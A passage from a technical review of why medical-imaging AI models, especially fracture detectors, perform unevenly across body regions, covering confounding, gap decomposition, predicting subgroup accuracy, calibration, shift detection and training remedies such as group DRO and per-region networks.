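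Breast density was the only significant factor behind false alarms. The odds of a false alarm were 2.4 times as high in dense breasts as in fatty ones, and 3.9 times as high in extremely dense breasts. Among the flagged patches, the odds of a miss were 2.6 times as high for architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape. Woo and colleagues also give a risk ratio of 1.04 for architectural distortion, which must be too low, because the network missed 19% of patches with distortion and 7% of all flagged patches.

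Race and age had seemed important before the adjustment. Woo and colleagues attribute the change to the removal of confounding, but their method for the unadjusted comparison also contributed. They resampled the test set 200 times and ran a t-test on the results, which makes even trivial differences look significant. For instance, the network found 92.8% of flagged patches in women over 70 and 92.2% in women under 50, with margins of error of 2.3 and 1.4 points, yet the t-test gave *p* < 0.001.

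Matching serves the same purpose through the choice of test cases. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip radiographs and tested it on others, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Each test used the same 207 fractures and a similar number of healthy hips, which were selected differently each time.

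| How the healthy hips resembled the broken ones | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient details, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient details and hospital details, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

In the last test the network did no better than guessing, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from clues about the patient and the hospital. A separate network could identify the scanner model from the image almost perfectly.

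This does not happen to every hip network. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the Adelaide hip network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had examined, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer details to match. The network did not depend on the clues tested, but it was still weaker on subtle fractures.

The scanner result also affects how to interpret image-quality scores. If an emergency department has an older scanner and receives most of the broken hips, a sharpness score will partly reflect which scanner took the image. Sharpness could then correlate with the network's answers even if blur did no harm.

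### Splitting a gap into parts

Once researchers know how sharp each image is, they can estimate how much of the accuracy gap between regions comes from sharpness. Suppose a network has the following sensitivities in two invented regions.

| | Sharp images | Sensitivity on sharp images | Sensitivity on blurred images | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.920 |
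| Region B | 50% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

The gap in sensitivity is 0.145. If 80% of the images from region B were sharp, as in region A, its sensitivity would be 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.82. Better images would therefore close 0.045 of the gap, slightly less than a third. The other 0.10 remains between images of equal sharpness and could come from labels, disease mix, training data or the difficulty of the anatomy.

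Economists use the same arithmetic, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects it to performance gaps in machine-learning models. The order of the steps generally affects the answer, but it does not here because blur lowers sensitivity by 0.15 in both regions. If region B's sensitivity on blurred images were 0.60 instead, the gap would be 0.195. Giving B the image mix of A would close 0.075 of it, but giving A the image mix of B would close only 0.045.

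One solution is to average over all possible orders, which gives 0.06 in this example. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used it to separate the effects of scanners and labelling on the performance of networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines drawn by seven experts.

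When the researchers trained on one expert's outlines and tested on another's, they attributed 7.4% of Dice, the measure of overlap between outlines, to labelling and 1.6% to scanning. When they tested at a new centre, they attributed 6.5% to scanning and 2.6% to labelling. This pattern makes sense, but the standard deviations, from 5.8% to 9.1%, are mostly larger than the effects. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two causes and have not yet tested the method on data where the right answer is known.

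*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares both groups on a shared mix of cases, in which each kind of case has a weight proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are its shares in the two groups. For regions A and B, 68% of the images in the shared mix are sharp. Moving from A's own images to this mix lowers accuracy by 0.018, the difference between the regions on the mix is 0.100, and moving from the mix to B's own images lowers accuracy by another 0.027. The two changes of mix together account for 0.045, as before.

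All these methods need the regions to overlap in image quality. If every image of region B were blurred, researchers could not tell how the network would read a sharp one. They also cannot compare regions by matching whole images, because rib and finger radiographs do not look alike. They have to match on something both regions share, such as sharpness. Separating the effect of region from that of image quality then depends on how well they measure the shared property.

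### When a third factor breaks the split

The calculation for regions A and B assumes that sharp and blurred images from the same region differ only in sharpness. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) provides a way to examine such assumptions, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the image to its quality score. Another runs from the image to the network's answer, and a third from that answer to whether it is right. No arrow runs from the score to the answer, so changing the score without changing the image would not change the answer. A score can predict errors only if it responds to the same features of the image that the network uses.

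Drenkow and Unberath tested whether image-quality metrics can predict when a network will be right, using everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Four metrics that need no clean copy of the image, including BRISQUE, predicted this with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.60. Another network's confidence in its own answer did much better, at 0.73 to 0.85. The tests included no medical images, but they suggest that using a metric like BRISQUE to separate the effect of image quality from other causes of an accuracy gap could assign too little of the gap to image quality, because the metric sorts the images badly.

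They also acknowledge that other factors may confound the relationship between image quality and performance. Injury severity is a plausible confounder for radiographs, because badly injured patients may move during the exposure, blurring the image, but have fractures that are easier to see. Suppose the fractures in region B divide as follows.

| | Share of fractures on sharp images | Share of fractures on blurred images | Sensitivity when sharp | Sensitivity when blurred |
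|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25% | 75% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mild | 75% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Sensitivity is still 0.85 on sharp images and 0.70 on blurred ones, so the earlier split does not change. But blur now lowers sensitivity by 0.20 for severe fractures and 0.40 for mild ones, which averages 0.25 across the fractures on blurred images. Raising the share of sharp images from 50% to 80% would add 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 to region B's sensitivity, not 0.045. The split understates the effect of blur because the fractures on blurred images are easier to detect on average.

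Injury can also make the split overstate the effect of image quality. Suppose the network finds 90% of simple fractures and 60% of complicated ones, whether or not the image is blurred. If complicated fractures make up a sixth of the fractures on sharp images and two-thirds of those on blurred images, sensitivity is again 0.85 on sharp images and 0.70 on blurred ones. The split would still assign 0.045 to image quality, although sharper images would not raise sensitivity.

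The overall figures are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart. Researchers could record the severity of each injury and make the comparison separately for severe and mild fractures. They could also add blur to sharp images, so that the amount of blur no longer depends on the injury.

The two methods work best together. When Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms, they analysed each type of breast lesion separately, because a relationship within subgroups can disappear or reverse when researchers pool them (Simpson's paradox). In the first version of region B, blurring all the sharp images together would show an average loss of 0.35, because most fractures on those images are mild. Separating the fractures by severity would show a loss of 0.40 for mild fractures and 0.20 for severe ones. Weighting these losses by the mix of fractures on the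 blurred images would give the correct average of 0.25. This estimate would still depend on how closely the artificial blur resembled the blur caused by patient movement.

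## Can accuracy on an anatomical subgroup be predicted before it is tested there?

Explaining why a network is weaker on one body region requires labelled images of that region, and often there are none. A hospital may have thousands of rib radiographs but no reference standard good enough to test a fracture detector against. Researchers have therefore tried to predict accuracy from information that is easier to collect: image quality scores, the make-up of the training set, the network's confidence in its answers, and groups of images that software finds automatically.

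### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images in every situation. Each method depends on an assumption about how the new images differ from the old ones.

In an invented example, a network reports a fracture whenever it detects a dark line in the bone. Among 1,000 wrist radiographs, it detects a line on 180 of the 200 broken wrists and on 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so it is right 90% of the time. It then reads 1,000 unlabelled rib radiographs and detects a line on 500, which could have at least three explanations.

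| Explanation | Broken ribs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures are more common, but lines appear on 90% of broken and 10% of healthy bones, as before | 500 | 90% |
| An image with a line, or without one, is as likely as before to show a fracture | about 360 | 83% |
| Fractures are as common as in wrists, and the extra lines are edges of overlapping structures | 200 | 66% |

Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. The network gives the same 1,000 answers in all three cases, so no calculation on those answers alone can show which accuracy is right.

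### Predicting from image quality

In the scaphoid study, accuracy fell linearly as PSNR and SSIM worsened. Every point on that line came from the same 640 radiographs of one bone, so it may not predict accuracy on a hospital's rib images from their average quality. The line's height reflects how hard scaphoid fractures are for that network on clean images, and its slope reflects how quickly image degradation hides them, and both may differ for ribs.

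If accuracy on wrists is 92% at a quality score of 1.0 and 82% at 0.8, a straight line through those points predicts 87% for rib images that average 0.9. But if the network is right on only 80% of perfect rib images and loses accuracy twice as fast as quality falls, the true figure is 70%. Researchers need labelled rib images to measure that starting accuracy and rate of loss, and the prediction was supposed to make those images unnecessary. PSNR and SSIM also need a clean original for comparison, and quality scores that don't need one vary with the anatomy.

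Garg and colleagues tested a similar extrapolation on everyday photographs. Using altered images of subgroups that the network had seen in training, they fitted a line between actual accuracy and a prediction based on the change in the network's average confidence. They then applied the line to new subgroups of the same 17 classes of living things, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Fitting the line cut the average error in predicted accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points, but a method without a fitted line had an error of 10.2. The predictor was confidence, not image quality, but the experiment shows that a relationship can hold within known groups and shift in new ones.

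Quality grades are more useful within one organ. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease and tested it on 26,150 photographs of the retina. It was right on 89.4% of the images that people had graded as excellent, 87.8% of the good ones and 84.5% of the adequate ones. A clinic with similar patients whose photographs were all adequate could reasonably expect about 84.5%. This prediction is possible only because the researchers had labelled photographs of each grade.

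### Predicting from the training data

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) found that the make-up of the training set, which is known before any test, can predict performance very precisely in one setting. Their networks learned only from healthy chest radiographs and gave a high score to any image that looked different. The researchers kept the training set the same size and varied the share of one patient group, such as women, from 0% to 100%.

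They measured performance with a variant of AUROC that plots sensitivity for all patients against the false positive rate within the group. A group whose healthy images score too high therefore does badly. Performance changed in a straight line with the group's share *s*:

performance(*s*) = (1 − *s*) × P₀ + *s* × P₁,

where P₀ is the performance when the training set contains nobody from the group, and P₁ the performance when it contains nobody else. If P₀ is 0.60 and P₁ is 0.68, a training set with a 25% share should give 0.62. Across sex, age and race, such estimates were off by only about 0.006 on average.

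The formula predicts how performance on a group would change if developers changed the training mix, but it cannot be applied to an untested group because P₀ and P₁ come from labelled test images of that group. The mix explained only part of the gaps between groups. Moving from one extreme of the mix to the other changed performance by about 0.04 to 0.09 for sex and age, but in one collection performance was still 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women when the training set contained equal numbers of each. Ordinary AUROC, calculated separately for each group, did not follow the straight line, which suggests that the mix mainly shifted the model's scores for a group up or down.

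The linear relationship probably does not hold across body regions. Men's and women's chests look much alike, so a network trained only on men has learned most of what a healthy woman's chest looks like, but one trained only on hands would classify every rib image as abnormal, broken or not. Adding the first few hundred rib images to its training set might help a great deal, and later ones much less. Most fracture detectors also learn from labelled examples of both broken and healthy bones, and in MURA the number of training studies did not consistently predict accuracy.

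Another finding about patient groups applies better to anatomical subgroups. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well a network can identify a patient's group from an image. They call this subgroup separability. Expressed as an AUROC, it ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest radiographs.

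The researchers then relabelled 25% of the diseased images in one group as healthy, trained networks on the faulty labels and tested them on the original ones. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Where it was higher, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The reason follows from the way a network's estimate combines the groups:

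P(disease | image) = Σ P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image).

Suppose a faint line on a radiograph means a fracture 60% of the time, but the training labels miss a quarter of rib fractures. A network that recognizes ribs learns a fracture probability of 0.75 × 60% = 45% for rib images with a faint line. With a threshold of 50%, it misses all of these fractures. If it could not tell ribs from an equally common, correctly labelled region, it would learn the average of 45% and 60%, or 52.5%, and flag faint lines in both regions.

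Networks can easily tell body regions apart, as the system that Shah and colleagues trained on MURA did. Labelling errors in one region should therefore mostly affect accuracy on that region, and anyone who knows that the labels for a region miss disease can predict that the network will miss it too. To find such errors, a radiologist has to re-read a sample of the training images, as Oakden-Rayner did.

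Separability alone cannot predict which region will have low accuracy. Ribs and femurs are both easy to recognize, so separability would be close to 1 for each. In the experiment, it mattered only when the labels were faulty. Networks trained on the original labels showed no sign of using group information.

### Predicting from the network's confidence

The simplest way to predict a network's accuracy on a subgroup is to average its confidence over the subgroup's images. For a yes-or-no question, the confidence is the network's score if it answers yes and 1 minus the score if it answers no. If the scores on five rib images are 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.30, the confidences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70. Their average is 0.80, so the predicted accuracy is 80%.

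This works only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Many networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the raw score by a number T, chosen on labelled images, before the sigmoid function converts it to a probability. A raw score of 2 normally becomes 0.88. With T = 2 it becomes 0.73, and with T = 0.75 it becomes 0.94.

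Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs a cut-off instead of accurate probabilities:

1. Run the network on labelled images of a familiar kind and count its errors. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong.
2. Find the confidence below which 10% of those images fall. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. Run the network on the unlabelled rib images and count how many fall below 0.7. Suppose 25% do.
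4. Predict that 25% of the answers on ribs are wrong, which means an accuracy of 75%.

The method assumes only that, on the new images, the share below the cut-off still equals the share the network gets wrong. These do not have to be the same images.

The table shows the average error of both predictions on photographs, in percentage points of accuracy, after temperature scaling.

| Test images | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
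|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial damage, including motion blur | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 20.1 |

Without temperature scaling, average confidence differed from actual accuracy by 24.6 points on the damaged photographs. Thresholded confidence predicted accuracy well on those photographs but much less well on new subgroups, and a new body region is more like a new subgroup than a damaged photograph.

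Even blur can make the method fail when the evidence of disease is small. Suppose 200 of 1,000 blurred rib radiographs show a fracture. In 100 of those 200, blur has completely erased the fracture line, and the network answers "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. On the other 900 images the method's assumption holds, with 90 wrong answers and 90 answers that have a confidence below 0.7. The method predicts an accuracy of 91%, but the true figure is 81%, and the network has missed at least half of the fractures. In the scaphoid study, blur mostly caused false alarms instead, which would mislead the method in the same way if the network made them with high confidence.

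DeepWrist, a wrist fracture detector, shows that there may be little warning of how accurate a network will be on a new group of patients. In *Critical Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Wrist Fracture Detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2020) trained it at a Finnish hospital and tested it on ordinary emergency cases and on patients whose doctors were unsure from the radiographs and ordered a CT scan. The accuracies are calculated from the other figures.

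| | Ordinary wrists | Wrists that needed a CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with a fracture) | 207 (129) | 105 (20) |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 60% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 86% |

The researchers also trained an ensemble of nine networks and measured how much their outputs varied on each patient. This variation separated the hard wrists from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68), so it would be of limited use to a hospital trying to spot hard cases without labels. In the missed case that the researchers illustrate, the fracture was not visible on the radiograph, so nothing in the image would have made the networks' outputs differ. Two radiologists each found only 40% of the fractures in the hard group.

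Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not have revealed most of the problem. In the hard group, accuracy fell by 7 points but sensitivity fell by 37, because most of the wrists were healthy. The ensemble might have given a stronger signal if the researchers had started its networks from weights trained on photographs. The hard group's sensitivity is also uncertain, between 40% and 80%, because the group included only 20 fractures.

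Calibration learned in one hospital may not help in another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two CNNs on chest radiographs from Stanford and tested them on radiographs from Boston for two conditions. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.13. The CNNs had been underconfident on 202 Stanford images, so temperature scaling set T between 0.75 and 0.82. In Boston, this scaling barely changed the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It also raised the confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 0.72 to 0.76, because a T below 1 raises the confidence of every answer.

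Heatmaps for one CNN highlighted the upper right of the lungs in 15 of its 18 confident, correct detections of a collapsed lung and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The CNN's confidence apparently reflected a pattern common in the Stanford images, possibly because doctors there often place catheters on that side, which can cause a collapsed lung. The number of cases is small, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

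*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, the most complete current tool. MOVAL calibrates confidence separately for each diagnosis, because networks tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several confidence measures.

Calibrated probabilities can also give an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose a network flags 20 of 100 unlabelled rib images, with an average fracture probability of 80%, and gives the other 80 an average probability of 5%. The expected number of fractures is 16 among the flagged images and 4 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. If the network is overconfident and 12 of the unflagged images show a fracture instead of 4, the true sensitivity is 16/28, or 57%.

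Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on two collections of artificially degraded photographs and on images of skin lesions from seven outside datasets. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its estimates were off by 8.1 points for AUROC and 15.8 for sensitivity. These averages include tasks with up to 100 classes, so they may not apply to fractures. But an error of 16 points is more than half of the 29-point difference in sensitivity between ribs and wrists in the pooled results for commercial detectors.

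The researchers recommend MOVAL when the scanner or hospital changes but the patients, patterns of disease and labelling rules stay similar. A new body region changes the patterns of disease. When changes are severe, they advise checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

Such a sample can be small. If a network's true accuracy on ribs is 75%, the typical error of an estimate from *n* randomly chosen labelled images is about 0.8 × √(0.75 × 0.25/*n*), or 6.6 percentage points with 27 images. The best version of average thresholded confidence had errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points on the four sets of new subgroups that Garg and colleagues used, so 27 labelled images would do at least as well. Estimating sensitivity takes more images, because only those with fractures count. At the 16% fracture rate of the Rotterdam rib images, finding 27 with fractures would take about 170 radiographs.

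### Letting software find the weak groups

A hospital may not know which groups to worry about. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested slice-discovery software, similar to the software that exposed the effect of chest drains, without giving it disease labels or patient records. The software sorts images into 15 groups using the diagnostic network's score and a description of each image from a general-purpose network trained on pictures and their captions. Researchers can adjust how much the score counts.

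When the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs, the software repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. On photographs of skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the diagnostic network classified correctly only 5% of the time. With so few malignant lesions, nearly all of those errors must have been false alarms.

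The same team examined the chest radiographs more closely in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex, other diseases and the direction of the X-ray beam. Part of the wider range comes from the mix of cases, since the share of patients with an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups but only from 10% to 24% across the recorded ones.

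Much of the weakest group's low accuracy comes from how the software forms groups. The diagnostic network classified 98% of the images in that group as "enlarged", so its 61% accuracy there was essentially the share of hearts that were enlarged. Across the whole test set, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that somewhat under 60% of the network's "enlarged" results were right. The software had therefore mostly grouped the network's positive results together, which makes its usual false positives look like a failure specific to that group. Without that group, the range is 0.76 to 0.92, close to the range for the recorded groups.

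Some of the other groups could still be useful warnings. In one group with many heavy men, the network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. The second-weakest group contained many patients with pacemakers. The recorded information could not explain every difference, because two groups with similar patients and images differed in sensitivity by 24 points.

The software needs no labels to form the groups, but researchers need disease labels to measure accuracy in each group, and patient records or a radiologist to work out what its images have in common. Hospitals usually record the body region, so the software would be most useful for finding weak groups within a region, such as rib images taken at an unusual angle. It could show a hospital which images to label first, but it cannot predict the accuracy on them.

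### Detecting that the images have changed

Testing whether the images have changed is less demanding than predicting accuracy. Koch and colleagues compared three such tests on unlabelled images. The best one trains a second network to tell new images from old ones, then runs it on images held back from training. The software subtracts the network's average output for the new images from its average output for the old ones. It then shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a change.

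The researchers applied the test to the retinal photographs by drawing the new images from only one kind of patient or one grade of quality. The table shows how often the test detected the difference, and how the disease-grading network's accuracy on each group compared with its overall accuracy of 86.8%.

| New images come only from | Detected with 30 images | Detected with 100 images | Difference in accuracy |
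|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of merely adequate quality | 73% | 100% | −2.3 points |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | −2.5 points |
| Women | 28% | 78% | +1.1 points |

The test detected a change that slightly raised accuracy as well as changes that lowered it. How easily it detected a change was also a poor guide to the size of the loss, since it needed far fewer images to detect other eye diseases than to detect poorer image quality, although the losses were nearly equal. The second network was trained on thousands of images, but with only 1% of them, the test still detected the quality change in 72% of samples of 100 images.

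This test can't show whether a diagnostic network will be accurate on a new region, because a switch from wrists to ribs would set it off even if the network read ribs perfectly. It is better suited to monitoring a region that researchers have already tested. For example, it might have given a warning at the hospital where RBfracture found only 75% of wrist and hand fractures, if the images there looked different from those at the other two hospitals. If the readers at that hospital had instead marked fractures by a different standard, the test would have found nothing, because the images would have looked the same.

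## Can the accuracy gaps be corrected?

Developers have tried to raise accuracy on the body regions where the software performs poorly by building a separate network for each region, changing how the networks are trained, and enhancing the images. Hospitals that use the software can adjust its thresholds and retake poor images. Each remedy addresses only some causes of a gap, and most have drawbacks, such as more false alarms or lower accuracy elsewhere.

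### A network for each region

Two networks can have similar overall accuracy but do better on different body regions. He, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *A calibrated deep learning ensemble for abnormality detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*, trained three CNNs on all seven arm regions in MURA and compared them on validation images, which developers hold back from training to choose between networks. A ResNet and a DenseNet had almost the same overall kappa (0.72 and 0.71), but the DenseNet was better on elbows (0.80 against 0.67) and the ResNet on shoulders (0.71 against 0.63).

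For each region, the researchers chose the network that did best on at least two of three measures, then trained it further on images of that region alone. They call the result a "calibrated" ensemble, although the method does not calibrate the network's probabilities. The table shows kappa on the test images.

| Region | ResNet trained on all regions | DenseNet trained on all regions | Network chosen and tuned for the region |
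|---|---|---|---|
| Humerus | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wrist | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Elbow | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Finger | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hand | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Forearm | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Shoulder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| All regions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The gap in kappa between the best and worst regions was 0.25 for the ResNet, 0.20 for the DenseNet, and 0.15 for the tuned networks. Tuning helped most with hands, where the tuned network found 75% of the abnormal images, compared with 61% for the ResNet. In the other six regions, tuning added at most 0.03 to the kappa of the better general network.

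He and colleagues chose the networks using validation images, not test images, so by their account the choice did not inflate the test results. However, the DenseNet's kappa on the validation images was within 0.02 of its kappa on the test images in every region, and identical in four. With 165 to 1,270 validation images per region, chance alone should typically produce differences of about 0.04. The close match may be luck, or the two sets may not have been fully separate.

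The results for fingers are also inconsistent. He and colleagues report a precision (the share of positive answers that are right) of 0.93, a sensitivity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.86. For every 100 abnormal images, that precision and sensitivity imply about 7 false alarms and 6 misses, or 13 errors. An accuracy of 0.86 would then require a total of about 93 images, which is impossible because the abnormal images alone number 100. Even allowing for rounding, the three figures could be consistent only if at least 96% of the images were abnormal, but only 54% (247 of 461) were. A sensitivity of about 0.80 would fit the other figures, including the kappa.

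Tuning by region worked less well for Shah and colleagues, who tested their networks on the same 3,197 images. Their network for hands was right on 95% of its training images but only 75% of the validation images, a sign of overfitting, in which a network partly memorizes its training images. Splitting a collection by region makes overfitting more likely because each network has fewer images to learn from. Scoring may also have contributed to the difference between the two studies, because He and colleagues averaged the scores for all views of a limb, while Shah and colleagues scored each image separately.

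A network can learn to read some body regions from images of others. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kutbi and colleagues trained a network on one MURA region at a time and tested it on the rest. A network trained on forearms classified 72% of elbow studies correctly. One trained on hands classified only 44% of humerus studies correctly, and one trained on shoulders classified 52% of wrist studies correctly, which is about as good as guessing. Forearm images might therefore improve a network for elbows, but hand images would probably add little to one for the humerus.

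Shah and colleagues also describe a system by Alzubaidi and colleagues that was trained on the other regions before shoulders. It reached 99.2% accuracy on shoulders, compared with 79.1% for three orthopedic surgeons. This result is hard to accept as a measure of diagnostic skill because Oakden-Rayner's re-reading suggests that many of MURA's shoulder labels are wrong. A system that matches 99% of them must also match many of the errors, perhaps because the test images were not independent of the training images.

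A better general network may improve overall accuracy more than separate networks would. *Google-MedGemma Based Abnormality Detection in Musculoskeletal radiographs* (2025) describes a single classifier built on a general medical model and reports an accuracy of 0.92 on MURA, against 0.87 for He and colleagues. These overall figures do not show whether the gap between regions narrowed. *Attention-Guided EfficientNet-B3 with Grad-CAM Visualization for 22-Class Bone Fracture and Anatomical-Region Classification* tested one network on 11 regions, requiring it to identify both the region and whether it was fractured. The network was right on 75% of 3,280 test images, but its accuracy still varied between regions.

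### Changing the training

The simplest way to improve training for a weak region is to add cases, but the kind of case matters as well as the number. Rajpurkar and colleagues list only 521 of the 2,018 hand studies in MURA's training set (26%) as abnormal, the lowest share of any region, compared with 1,457 of the 2,821 shoulder studies (52%). Adding more normal hand studies would do little to teach a network what abnormal hands look like.

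If no new cases are available, developers can give more weight to the ones they have. To give all seven MURA regions equal influence, each humerus study would need almost six times the weight of a wrist study (3,460 / 592 = 5.8). Unequal weights waste some of the data. According to a formula from survey statistics, cases with weights *w* carry about as much information as

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

equally weighted cases. For MURA's 13,457 training studies, that is about 9,700. Balancing the regions would therefore cost the equivalent of more than a quarter of the training data for anything the regions have in common.

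Worst-group optimization adjusts each group's weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) explains the standard method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). After each training step, the software multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current error and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

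Suppose wrists, fingers and ribs start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With η = 1, the first step changes the weights to 25%, 30% and 45%. If the errors stay the same for ten steps, ribs end up with 98% of the weight, and the network learns almost nothing from wrists and fingers. Errors on ribs could stay high because the fractures are invisible on the radiographs or the labels are wrong, in which case the method would concentrate on the region the network can learn least from.

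That CT study warns that this kind of collapse occurs with large steps on small datasets, and it adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With a common form of this penalty, the best weights are proportional to e^(L/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. In the example, λ = 0.5 would keep the ribs' weight at 57%, however many steps the training took. The penalty does not solve the problem of very small groups. One group in the study, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training cases, few enough for a network to memorize.

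Methods designed to reduce accuracy gaps between patient groups have mostly failed to outperform ordinary training, which minimizes the average error. *MEDFAIR* (2022) tested these methods on a large set of medical image collections and found none significantly better than ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat them. Random alterations of the training images improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

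How researchers group the data also affects how well these corrections work. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), group DRO and resampling helped the weakest group under some groupings and lowered its accuracy under others. Body region may be the wrong grouping. If a network does badly on fingers because it misses worn joints, weighting all finger images more heavily would also add weight to those with metal plates, which it already classifies accurately.

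Larger input images can help when signs of disease are too fine to show at low resolution, as with small breast masses. There is little scope to do this with MURA, because its public images are at most 512 pixels wide or high. BoneView, the commercial fracture detector, reads radiographs at full size, according to the review *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning*. Its AUROC on ribs was still only 0.75, so low resolution is probably not the main problem there.

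### Training on poor images

Adding blurred images to the training set can help a network that fails on them only because they are unfamiliar, as Makino and colleagues found with soft tissue lesions on mammograms. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), which used non-medical images, CNNs trained only on clean images correctly classified about 20% of strongly blurred test images. When 10% to 20% of the training images were blurred, accuracy on the blurred test images rose above 80%. But accuracy on clean images fell as that share grew, by around 20% at the two stronger levels of blur.

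Training a diagnostic network on noisy images can raise its accuracy without helping it find more disease. In a 2026 experiment, researchers added three kinds of noise to 780 breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, a small CNN trained on clean images was right on about 46% of images. Training it on equally noisy images raised its accuracy to 72%, but it found a smaller share of the malignant tumours than before. The same happened with Inception V3, a larger network.

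The small CNN's original sensitivity to cancer was partly misleading. Under severe noise, it tended to call benign tumours malignant, which caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Training on noisy images probably removed many of these false alarms along with some correct detections. The accuracies may also be too high, because the researchers treated each scan and its lesion outline as separate images and did not keep the pair together when they divided the data. The network could therefore have learned from one image of a tumour and been tested on the other.

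Poor images may still be worth collecting for a body region with few good ones. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) trained a network on a tenth of one site's high-resolution skin images and on low-resolution images donated by other sites. This network did better than one trained on the high-resolution images alone. Blurring the donated images or adding noise before shrinking them generally reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

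### Enhancing the images

Software can also sharpen an image or reduce its noise before the diagnostic network reads it. The enhanced image cannot contain more information about the patient than the original, because the software calculates one from the other. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality,

I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; X),

where X is the original image, Y is the enhanced one, D is whether the patient has the disease, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Enhancement can still help a particular network by making an image look more like its training images. It can also remove signs of disease or create false ones.

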